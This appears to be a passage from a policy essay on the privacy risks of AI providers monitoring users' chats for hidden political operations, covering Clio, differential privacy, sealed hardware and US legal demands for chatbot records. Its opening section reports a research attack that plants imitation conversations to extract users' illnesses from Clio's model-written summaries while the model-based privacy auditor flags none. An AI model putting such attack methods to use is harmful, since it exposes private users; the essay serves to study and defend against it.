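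The targets were 100 invented medical conversations, each mixed separately with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the illness. When Clio ran on Claude models, a cautious attacker named an illness for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. An attacker who always answered was right for 39, compared with 22 for one who guessed without Clio's output. The attack became much harder as the number of conversations grew, and with 100,000 it worked on only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

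The auditing step didn't help. Across four families of models, the attack extracted illnesses from 163 group descriptions, and the auditor didn't mark any of them as a privacy violation.

Anthropic regards this kind of attack as impractical. In August 2026 it published results from three outside research groups that had used the system to study Claude's users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing a study's dates or questions, and that random sampling would select few of them. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know the dates and questions, and that malicious actors reportedly already insert very large numbers of conversations.

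For the same release, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the group descriptions. The team identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. This is good evidence that outsiders can learn little about individuals from the published descriptions. But Anthropic's definition of the threat leaves out its own internal use of the system, which matters most for monitoring. A government that wanted to know what a particular strike organiser had asked would also probably find it easier to demand the conversation than to plant 49 imitations.

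### When staff can trace a group back to accounts

Clio's anonymity depends on why Anthropic runs it. For research, staff receive only the group descriptions and totals. For safety investigations, Anthropic uses a different version, according to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. This version omits the minimum group size and the privacy audit because it is meant to find accounts that break the rules and act against them. When a group looks suspicious, designated staff can read conversations flagged for possible violations.

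The research version can also lead to an investigation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that when a study turns up violations, the company passes the aggregated data to its safety team. The data doesn't name anyone, but the team could use it to decide what to search for in the version that does.

A strike organiser therefore can't rely on such a system being described as "anonymous". The company has the original conversations on its servers until it deletes them, and its policy determines who can connect them to a group.

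Anthropic has a practical reason to remove the protections in safety work. If it ran the research version on a tenth of the hypothetical provider's conversations, each operation would contribute about 20 conversations, and a minimum group size of 50 could remove them. If it ran that version on all 10 million, an operation's lists, memos and schedules would probably end up in separate groups, each with thousands of innocent conversations. *Clio* acknowledges that the system isn't useful for finding rare but serious misuse. The coordinated abuse the system did find was repetitive. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and in another, the accounts all used the same complicated prompt.

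### Differential privacy and small conspiracies

Clio's privacy depends on language models following their instructions. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, usually by adding random noise to published statistics. A method is differentially private at the user level if adding or removing all of one account's records changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. The provider chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy but requires more noise. The formal definition in Liu, Cohen and colleagues' *Urania* (2025) also allows a small extra probability, which is set to zero here.

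Suppose the provider publishes the number of accounts that asked about emergency powers last month. One account can change the true number by at most one. With ε = 0.1, the provider would randomly raise or lower the number before publishing it, typically by about ten. Any published number is then at most 1.11 times as likely with a particular person's account as without it, so it reveals almost nothing about that person.

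The guarantee for a group follows from the guarantee for one account. If 20 accounts are removed one at a time, each removal changes the probability by at most a factor of e^0.1, so all 20 change it by at most a factor of e^(20 × 0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4. For k accounts, the limit is a factor of e^(kε).

This also limits how well anyone can use the statistics to detect a hidden operation. Imagine an alarm that goes off whenever the published figures look suspicious, and that goes off by mistake in 1% of months. The last column gives the highest possible chance that it goes off when the group is active:

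| Group | Accounts | Largest factor, with ε = 0.1 | Highest chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| A hidden operation | 20 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| The strike coalition | 40 | 54.6 | 54.6% |

An alarm based on these statistics would miss the operation at least 92.6% of the time. Statistics that protect individuals also tend to hide small conspiracies, because a conspiracy of 20 people is only slightly more visible than one person. The lawful coalition has a weaker privacy guarantee than the plotters because it is larger.

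If the provider chose a larger ε, such as 1, the noise would typically be about one account, and 20 extra accounts would stand out from it. But they would still be hard to notice among innocent users. If 50,000 accounts asked about emergency powers in an ordinary month, 20 more would be an increase of 0.04%, and a single news story could cause a much larger one. The larger ε would also weaken everyone's protection, since one account could change the probability of a result by a factor of 2.7.

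Repeated publication weakens the guarantee too, because the values of ε add up. Twelve monthly reports with ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 1.2 for someone who uses the service all year, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3.

### One conversation or one user

Many systems protect each conversation rather than each user. *Urania* describes a Google system that works much like Clio but adds noise to the group centres, group sizes and keyword counts. A language model then writes each group's description from the keywords alone. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied this system to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about image generation. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and dropped groups with fewer than 50 conversations.

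An ε of 0.04 is lower than the 0.1 in the example, but it applies to only one conversation. For a person with ten conversations, the factor could be e^0.4, or about 1.5. For an operation with 200, it could be e^8, or about 3,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Razeghi (2026) makes the same objection to conversation-level guarantees in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*. His method caps each user's total contribution before adding noise, so a heavy user gets the same protection as an occasional one, although a plotter with 20 accounts still counts as 20 users.

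Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models and a very loose ε of 25, the cautious attack was right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise made the system name illnesses that nobody in the group had. That protects patients, but a political monitor that worked the same way would sometimes report plots that didn't exist.

More detailed statistics would face the same limits. *SHIP* (2026) criticises group summaries because they don't show how attributes occur together, and proposes a differentially private system that does. Such a system could estimate how many users asked for both a staff list and a memo on emergency powers, which is closer to what a search for power grabs needs. But with a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each user, the alarm would still catch a 20-account operation at most 7.4% of the time.

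A provider could reasonably use differential privacy to publish how the public uses AI in politics. To catch plotters, it would need a separate record that can single out small groups of accounts, and that record can't have a strong differential privacy guarantee.

### Private processing in sealed hardware

A provider could still try to keep that record from its own employees. Some processors can encrypt a program's memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it, and can prove to outsiders which program is running. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system built on this technology. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs on such processors, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. A language model classifies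 each upload separately, and the system adds noise to the totals before anyone at the company receives them.

Outsiders can check much of this. Google publishes the code, and a public log records the approved programs and lists. A device uploads data only if the key service and the list both appear in the log. Google has used the system in production, for example to find out what people record with its Recorder app.

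The system hides individual records and intermediate results from staff, but Cheu and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. An operator might learn something from the length of the encrypted data or from how long a program takes to run. Users have to trust that the chip maker isn't cooperating with the provider. Outsiders can't verify that the system deletes data on time.

Sealed hardware enforces whatever rule the approved program contains. Google's program releases only noisy totals, which would hide a small conspiracy. A provider could instead approve a monitor that compares accounts and releases the suspicious ones. Staff would then have no access to the other conversations, which would be an improvement on an ordinary log. But the hardware would also release every conversation the monitor flagged by mistake.

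It would also protect users only partly from legal orders. If an agency demanded the text of last month's uploads, the company might be unable to produce it, because the keys go only to programs on the original list. But the agency could ask for a new program that releases everything a named person writes in future, and devices would accept that program once it appeared in the public log. The log would make the change harder to keep secret if somebody was checking it, but wouldn't prevent the change. A government with power over both the provider and the chip maker could also undermine their assumed independence. Splitting the decryption keys among several holders might make legal orders harder to carry out.

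These protections cover only the copy inside the sealed hardware. A chatbot provider normally receives the user's words in readable form to answer them. If it also keeps an ordinary log, its staff can read the log and an agency can demand it. To prevent this, a provider would have to run the AI model itself in sealed hardware, as in the Apple and Meta systems that Cheu and colleagues mention.

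## Finding out what governments can compel

How hard it is for a government to get records from a provider depends mainly on the kind of data it wants.

### The American routes and what each one yields

In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind. It makes the contents of a communication harder for the government to get than non-content data. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, can impose stricter requirements than the statute.

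| Demand | Who approves it | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | The agency that wants the data | Basic non-content data, such as name, address, IP addresses, login times and payment details |
| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor, usually without a judge | The same basic non-content data |
| Court order under the Act | A judge, who needs specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Other non-content data, such as fuller logs of activity |
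| Search warrant | A judge, who needs probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime | Content data as well |
| National security letter | The FBI, without a judge | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Foreign-intelligence order | A special court that sits in secret and approves some individual targets and some whole programmes | Content and non-content data |

The two kinds of subpoena yield similar data but differ in force. If a company declines an administrative subpoena, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, though prosecutors issue most subpoenas in its name. Anyone who ignores one risks fines or jail. According to Just Security, an online law journal, courts presume these subpoenas are reasonable, so a challenger has to show "no reasonable possibility" that the material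 is relevant to an investigation.

Investigators can also have records preserved while they prepare a demand. OpenAI's rules for government requests (2026) say the company will preserve a user's data for up to 90 days after a valid request from an agency, and for another 90 if the agency renews it. Together, these periods can delay a conversation's deletion by about six months.

Under the same rules, OpenAI promises to notify a user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice, as it often does. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that courts can issue gag orders for chatbot conversations as they do for email, and under current law these orders can last indefinitely.

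Users in Europe have somewhat more protection on paper. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary serves them and, except in an emergency, requires an order authorised by a judge before it discloses any user data. In Chicago, by contrast, an agency could get a strike organiser's name from OpenAI with a subpoena.

### Whether prompts and answers are "contents"

If prompts and answers count as contents, investigators generally need a warrant to read them. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that both are contents. The Act protects electronic communications, and for more than 20 years courts have accepted that these include data passing between a browser and a website, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries and entries in web forms as contents, and a prompt is much like a search query. The model's answer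 counts too, because the statutory definition covers information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, also specialists in surveillance law, use the Act's legislative history to support the same reading of prompts.

Federal investigators have acted as if this were right. In 2025, a Homeland Security agent who wanted ChatGPT records applied for a warrant under the Act, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Pfefferkorn concedes that the Homeland Security agent may have copied the wording from a template for email. The xAI warrant is sealed, so outsiders don't know which law it relied on.

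The Act's text also lets investigators obtain some stored contents with a subpoena or court order if they notify the user. The general practice of requiring a warrant comes from *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email. Technology companies have mostly insisted on warrants since then, and OpenAI's rules explicitly require them. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions subpoenas and court orders alongside warrants.

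Monitoring could weaken the statutory protection. The part of the Act that covers rented storage and processing protects contents only if the provider isn't authorised to access them for purposes other than storage and processing. If a provider's terms allow it to search conversations for plotters, a government lawyer could argue that this protection no longer applies. The Act also protects contents held by communications services, but courts have disagreed about which stored messages that covers. Users would still have the protection of the Fourth Amendment. A provider would be wise to get legal advice before it rewrites its terms.

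It is even less clear how courts would classify the records a monitor creates. A safety score or an embedding is computed from what the user wrote, so "substance, purport, or meaning" seems broad enough to cover it. But an agency could try to avoid the question by asking only for names. Suppose the hypothetical provider's monitor has compared users' conversations and placed 3,000 accounts in a cluster about the general strike, creating a list that would not otherwise exist. A subpoena for the names of everyone in that cluster would cover only non-content data, but the reply would reveal what 3,000 people had been writing about. The provider could object that the list itself discloses contents, and it would probably have the better argument, but it would have to persuade a court.

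### The warrant that started from two prompts

The best-documented demand for AI records began without a name. In October 2025 the Forbes journalist Thomas Brewster reported what he called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes how investigators used it:

1. An agent from Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, chatted undercover with the anonymous administrator of several child-abuse sites.
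2. The administrator talked about using ChatGPT and repeated some of the prompts and answers.
3. The agent put two distinctive prompts and ChatGPT's answers into a warrant application, with evidence linking their author to the sites.
4. The warrant ordered OpenAI to hand over the names, addresses and payment data associated with the account, as well as the user's other conversations.
5. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

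Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly limited. The agent had one suspect and plenty of evidence about him, and the exchanges were so specific that OpenAI was very unlikely to identify the wrong person. Still, the warrant worked as a reverse search, a demand that a company identify the users who match a given prompt, place or keyword. As Pfefferkorn notes, a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably list every account that entered it.

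### From one suspect to everyone who asked about a strike

An agency could use this method against a protest simply by searching for a less distinctive prompt. Suppose it asks the hypothetical provider for every account that discussed the planned general strike last month, and the provider finds 3,000. Only 40 of them, about 1.3%, belong to organisers on the coalition's staff. The rest include workers wondering whether they would lose a day's pay, managers arranging cover, reporters, and commuters who want to know if the trains will run.

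The agency could find the strike committee by borrowing a procedure that Google developed with police for searches of location data. The provider would first give it the relevant records of all 3,000 accounts, with numbers in place of names. Officers would pick out perhaps 200 accounts that had worked on lists of workplaces or message schedules, and ask for more of their conversations. They would then ask for the names behind the 50 that looked most important. When police are looking for a robber, narrowing the list protects innocent people. Here it would spare the commuters but lead officers to the committee's members, who are innocent too.

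Cross-user monitoring would make such a search much easier. In the 2025 case the agent knew roughly what the suspect had typed. A provider looking for people discussing a labor strike, with only the stored text, could search for the word "strike", but it would miss people who wrote about a walkout and find many who wrote about baseball. With embeddings it could search by meaning. If it had already clustered the conversations and scored them for suspicion, it would have done most of the search before the agency asked.

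OpenAI's rules require a request to identify the accounts "unambiguously". Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that rule to a prompt that many people had entered, and whether it would fight a warrant based on prompts about protesting. OpenAI could refuse and ask a court to cancel the demand, but its rules don't bind the judge.

### What *Chatrie* decided and left open

Reverse searches for location became routine within a few years. A geofence warrant orders a company to identify the phones that were near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026), the Supreme Court's first ruling on such warrants.

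The case arose from the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for data on phones within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's, and the federal government charged him.

The Court held, six to three, that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they acquired Chatrie's data, because people reasonably expect privacy in records of their phone's location. The majority said this protection doesn't depend on how much information the police obtain, rejecting the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to matter. It also rejected the government's appeal to the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they share with others. It reasoned that someone who uses ordinary phone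 services hasn't shared the resulting data in the usual sense.

That refusal matters for chatbots because a government could otherwise claim that anyone who types a plan into ChatGPT has shared it with OpenAI. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) observe in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that the opinion undercuts this claim, though it never mentions AI. The majority also compared location records to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A draft memo in a chatbot account looks much like one of these documents. However, the law firm Paul Weiss considers the comparison a side remark, which lower courts don't have to follow.

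The Court left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court, which must now decide whether each of the three steps was specific enough and supported by probable cause. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the warrant invalid because officers could obtain more sensitive information at the later steps without going back to a judge. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says nobody yet knows whether a valid geofence warrant is possible.

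This open question matters most for the strike coalition. After *Chatrie*, the agency would probably need a warrant to search for people who discussed the strike, but a judge might grant it. A warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and a lawful strike isn't a crime. But a government in the middle of a power grab could try to make it one by banning the strike under its emergency powers.

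Keyword searches are closer to prompt searches, and state courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant for them. Paul Weiss contrasts a 2023 Colorado decision that they do with a 2025 Pennsylvania decision that they don't. The firm expects lawyers to argue over whether *Chatrie* now extends to keyword searches.

No published ruling seems to have applied *Chatrie* to chatbot records by early December 2026, though courts are getting more opportunities to do so. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 American cases in two years in which AI conversations served as evidence. Even if a court finds that police searched such records unlawfully, prosecutors may still be able to use them, because American courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Excluding evidence also does little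 for organisers whom the government wants to identify and intimidate, since it may have no plan to try them.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposes banning reverse searches by default and permitting only listed kinds, starting with geofence warrants for serious crimes. His proposal would also add supervision by judges and cap the number of people a company could identify. Under this scheme, a search by prompt would be illegal until Congress allowed it.

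In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says that as a result it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. An AI provider that wants to compare accounts can't easily do the same, because its monitor needs records from all of them in one place.

### How often governments ask AI companies for data

Published figures show that demands are still few but are growing quickly:

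| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI's latest numbers come from its *Trust & transparency* web page. Both main kinds of request rose about elevenfold in eighteen months. A larger user base must explain some of the increase, and the totals remain tiny for a service that had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. But Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests that demand can grow very fast once investigators learn what a company can provide.

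Companies turn down some requests. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received and 146 of the 224 non-content requests. Anthropic disclosed data in response to both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, and seven of the 20 non-content requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts.

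The counts don't show the purpose of each demand. A subpoena for a protest organiser's name and a subpoena for a swindler's each add one to the total. A reverse search that exposed 3,000 people would also add only one, although figures for the number of accounts affected would show its size.

National security demands are missing from the table because the government allows companies to report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reports a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, so the actual number could be zero or more than three times the number of ordinary content requests it received. Anthropic publishes its range a year late, and its range for 2024 was 0 to 99.

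These statistics don't cover many other ways of getting the same information. Police who seize an unlocked phone can read its owner's chats without contacting the provider. Anthropic encourages agencies to take their demands directly to its business customers where possible, and it wouldn't count a demand that a union or an employer received. Criminal Legal News reports that federal agencies buy location data from the advertising industry without a warrant, and no count of legal demands would include a similar purchase of chat data. OpenAI has a separate process for civil lawsuits, such as the one in which The New York Times obtained an order to preserve ChatGPT conversations. The statistics also leave out a provider's voluntary reports to the police.

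### Subpoenas for the names of immigration-enforcement critics

There seems to be no publicly known case in which the US government demanded AI records because of lawful political speech, though it has many times demanded records from other companies for that reason. All the cases in this section involved social media or email.

The main agency is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of Homeland Security that arrests and deports immigrants. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, reports that ICE sent nearly 500 administrative subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020. It isn't clear how many of those were about critics. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Homeland Security had sent hundreds of subpoenas in recent months asking who was behind accounts that criticised ICE or pointed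 out where its agents were, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of them.

Other companies, and sometimes the same ones, have resisted. Large social media companies did so privately in a handful of known cases, according to Techdirt's *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back On ICE Subpoenas* (2026). Reddit says it routinely objects to overbroad demands. But Bloomberg's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* (2026) found that platforms typically notify the user rather than contest the subpoena themselves. The user then has a short time to find a lawyer and go to court.

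When users challenged these subpoenas, Homeland Security often withdrew them. It demanded the details of one man who had emailed an ICE attorney to ask for "common sense and decency" in an immigrant's case, then dropped the demand soon after he challenged it. His lawyers knew of several similar cases. A withdrawal protects that user but prevents a ruling on whether the subpoena was legal, so the next user has to start from the beginning.

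In at least two cases, the government withdrew a demand for a user's data, only for a stronger one to follow. In early March 2026, Reddit told an anonymous user that Homeland Security wanted the user's personal data under a law on customs and trade. The user's lawyers challenged the summons in California, and the government withdrew it. Prosecutors in Washington then issued a grand jury subpoena telling Reddit to deliver much the same information to an ICE office. A user of X had a similar experience that spring.

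Grand jury subpoenas have proved much harder to stop. In June, Judge James Boasberg declined to cancel the Reddit subpoena and kept the proceedings secret (Civil Liberties Defense Center, *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision*, 2026). The user's lawyers appealed. The judge agreed to pause disclosure until the appeals court rules (Civil Liberties Defense Center, *What Happens When the Government Doesn’t Like Your Posts?*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in late October, when civil-liberties and trade groups filed a brief supporting the user (Trujillo, *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users*, 2026).

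In November four other users filed a class action against what prosecutors call "Investigation 18". ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) states that the initial filings point to 35 grand jury subpoenas and that the actual number is probably much higher. The subpoenas concerning the four plaintiffs went to Bluesky, X and Meta. The government has until December 14 to respond, and the judge will hear arguments on January 6, according to The Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

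The government's public justification is officer safety. Bloomberg reports that Homeland Security officials say publishing officers' personal details could endanger them and their families, and that the department has claimed enormous increases in assaults and death threats. The Reddit user's lawyers say the department offers no evidence for those figures. The Justice Department wouldn't discuss the subpoenas or name the crimes it was investigating.

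This justification is stronger for some posts than for others. The X user's post, which his lawyer describes as sarcastic, contained an address and was about an ICE officer who had shot a protester. One of the four plaintiffs wrote "Burn ICE to the ground." A prosecutor could reasonably want to rule out a threat in cases like these. A threat is harder to see in a college student's obscene remarks about ICE and the president, or in a polite email to an attorney. Because grand jury proceedings are secret, outsiders can't check which explanation fits the other subpoenas.

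In the social media cases, the posts were public and the government needed only a name, whereas chatbot conversations are private and an agency would normally need a warrant to read them. But once a platform has given an agency a critic's email address, the agency can ask AI companies to preserve any account under that address while it looks for grounds for a warrant. If a monitor has flagged the account as part of a possible hidden operation, and the agency learns of the flag, it could help to supply those grounds. The hypothetical provider's monitor would flag about 147,000 innocent conversations a month in this way.

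### Earlier cases and states that require logging

Governments have also sought records about elected opponents. In 2018, during Donald Trump's first presidency, the Justice Department subpoenaed Apple for communications data on two Democratic members of Congress, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Gag orders kept the subpoena secret until 2021, so neither member could challenge it at the time. A gag order about a chatbot account would likewise bar the AI provider from telling the user.

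Governments can use non-content data to help send someone to prison. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website a summary of government instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The government already had the email's text and wanted to tie it to a person. A Yahoo subsidiary gave the authorities information about the account, and a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison in 2005.

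Some states dictate what companies must keep. A 2016 Russian law required messaging and other internet services to store the contents of users' communications for six months and the metadata for a year. Security agencies could access the stored material without showing the company court authorisation. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), brought by a user of the messaging app Telegram, the European Court of Human Rights held that these requirements violated the right to private life. By then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction. The case concerned messages between people, not conversations with AI.

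China has applied similar duties to AI. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to help the security agencies. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity to save the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. Chinese law treats much political organising as subversion, so an AI provider there must report some of the people whom a monitor for power grabs elsewhere would flag only by mistake.

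An American provider can stay out of such a country, or refuse demands from abroad that conflict with its principles. OpenAI's rules allow it to answer some foreign demands directly, if doing so is consistent with American law and international human rights norms, and to send others through treaties between governments. A provider with offices and employees in the country would find it much harder to refuse. If it already ran cross-user monitoring elsewhere, it also couldn't claim it had no way to find the people the government wanted.

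## Limiting what the provider can do with the records

A provider needs no warrant or subpoena to read its own records. Its managers could use them for the company's commercial or political ends, and an employee could look people up out of curiosity or for a foreign government. The company can also report a user to the police or another authority on its own initiative (a referral). A rule against one of these does little to prevent the others, so each needs its own limit.

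### Training, human review and advertising

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the French law professor Christakis (2026) compared the published policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. He found that all five companies train their models on consumers' conversations by default. Anthropic was the last major provider to adopt this default, in September 2025. Users can opt out, but Google users who do so generally lose their saved chats. At least two other providers treat one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button as permission to use the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out.

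All five companies also reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini displays a plain warning. All five promise not to sell chat data. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, calls these promises genuine but points out that providers still share data with cloud companies, outside reviewers and other contractors. Users usually can't find out who these contractors are or what they can read.

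OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 for American adults on its Free and Go plans. Ads are personalised by default, and if a user also has ChatGPT's memory switched on, the system uses past chats to choose them. A system that can infer from someone's chats that they want a new car could probably also infer that they're likely to join a strike. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI uses its system that way.

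Christakis found widespread opacity but no pattern of abuse. However, the study relied on what the companies publish and show to users and didn't audit what they do internally, so it could hardly have found hidden abuse.

### What a company could learn from its critics' drafts

AI companies now have a large stake in politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter rules. After the November midterms, the news site Transformer concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and AI safety groups had done well.

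The companies also try to shape particular laws. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. OpenAI says it has called for changes to SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced models. In Canada, Bill C-34 would regulate chatbots as well as social media, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to a summary by the law firm Torys, *Bill C-34* (2026).

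According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), Canadian legislators will start considering amendments to that bill in the new year. Suppose an opposition member's aide uses ChatGPT to draft an amendment on chatbots. The successive drafts could reveal which wording the party would settle for, which of its own arguments it considers weak and which other members it hopes to win over. OpenAI's lobbyists would find this useful, especially before the amendment became public. If the company had already clustered political conversations by meaning, the lobbyists could find the drafts without knowing the aide's name.

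OpenAI has shown that it can reconstruct a political project starting from AI-generated social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigating such posts led the company to a supposed expert community based in Israel, a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The company had good reason to investigate, because the operators were hiding who they were. But similar skills and records would also let a company study a real think tank that was campaigning against it.

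There seems to be no public evidence that any AI company has searched its records for this purpose. A company that did so would risk losing the trust of its business customers, since a single whistleblower could expose the search. That risk probably deters a standing programme of searches more than it deters an executive who wants one question answered the night before a vote. It would also be a much weaker deterrent to executives who were taking part in a power grab themselves, which is one of the dangers Forethought describes.

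The natural way to limit the provider is to ban secondary use. The provider could then use monitoring records only to look for listed kinds of misuse, and not for training, advertising, lobbying or research on competitors. The ban should also cover safety scores, embeddings and clusters derived from the records, because a ready-made list of accounts discussing an amendment is more useful to a lobbyist than the raw text.

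Christakis proposes a similar "Sealed Mode" for health conversations. The provider wouldn't use them for training or advertising, would delete them quickly by default, and would let staff read them only in exceptional cases that meet written criteria. A version for political conversations could still allow a monitor, since the proposal permits narrow safety exceptions if the provider defines them in advance.

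Most of the protections consumers have today are promises the provider can revise, as Anthropic did with its policy on training. A ban would offer little protection in a political crisis if the provider could drop it the same way, so it should be in a statute, or at least in a contract that users can enforce in court.

### Employees who look people up

Even if a company keeps its promises, one of its employees may misuse the records. The best-known example comes from Twitter, where, according to the US Justice Department, Saudi officials recruited two employees in 2014 and 2015. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer whose job didn't require access to users' private information. In about six months he looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, including some that Saudi police had asked Twitter about. He obtained non-content data such as email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses,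 which can be enough to identify an anonymous critic. He left for Saudi Arabia the day after managers confronted him. In 2022 a jury convicted the other employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent.

Alzabarah could look up accounts his handlers already knew about, but an employee with access to a cross-user monitor could search by topic and find organisers no government had yet noticed.

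The hypothetical provider would need about 80 people to review its 147,000 false alarms a month. If each reviewer had a one in 100 chance of being willing to pass information to a government or a political faction, there would be a 55% chance that at least one reviewer would be willing to do so. The damage that person could do depends on how the provider distributes the work.

Suppose the monitor flags 90 of the strike coalition's conversations, as it might at the rate Sun and colleagues calculated for innocent lookalikes. If the provider assigns conversations at random and reviewers can't search for others, the disloyal reviewer will probably receive only one or two of the 90. If the provider instead groups related conversations into files of 50, so that reviewers can recognise a plot split across conversations, the coalition's will fill about two files. The disloyal reviewer then has only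 about a one in 40 chance of receiving one of these files in a given month, but that file could contain more than half of the coalition's flagged conversations.

Separating the teams that handle the records reduces the risk of employees spying on users. The engineers who maintain the monitor don't need to know whose conversations it processes, and reviewers can read conversations labelled with numbers instead of account names. A small third group could hold the key that links numbers to accounts, and use it only after reviewers had explained in writing why they needed a name. Lobbyists, sales staff and product researchers would have no access. An employee who wanted to spy on a user would then usually need an accomplice in another team, although some conversations would contain details that identify the user.

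This arrangement protects users from employees but not from the company's leaders, who can reorganise the teams or order them to cooperate. Some engineers may also need broad access to repair the system, unless the provider runs it in sealed hardware.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Outsiders will find it hard to confirm that a company has separated its teams. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had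 guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times had reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude was not trained on user transcripts and the company's biology team cannot access them.

The resemblance alone proves little, because two groups that search similar DNA data can find the same thing independently. The Copenhagen researchers can check when they shared their work and which privacy settings they had chosen, but not whether their text entered a training set or whether an Anthropic employee opened it.

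Anthropic's statement about training is also hard for an outsider to interpret, because Christakis found that the company has trained on consumer conversations by default since September 2025. Anthropic may have been referring to the model that ran the search, or to accounts that it exempts from training. An independent examiner would need Anthropic's permission, but could probably settle most of the dispute by searching the training data for the team's text, reading the instructions that the agents received and checking whether anyone in the biology team had opened the transcripts.

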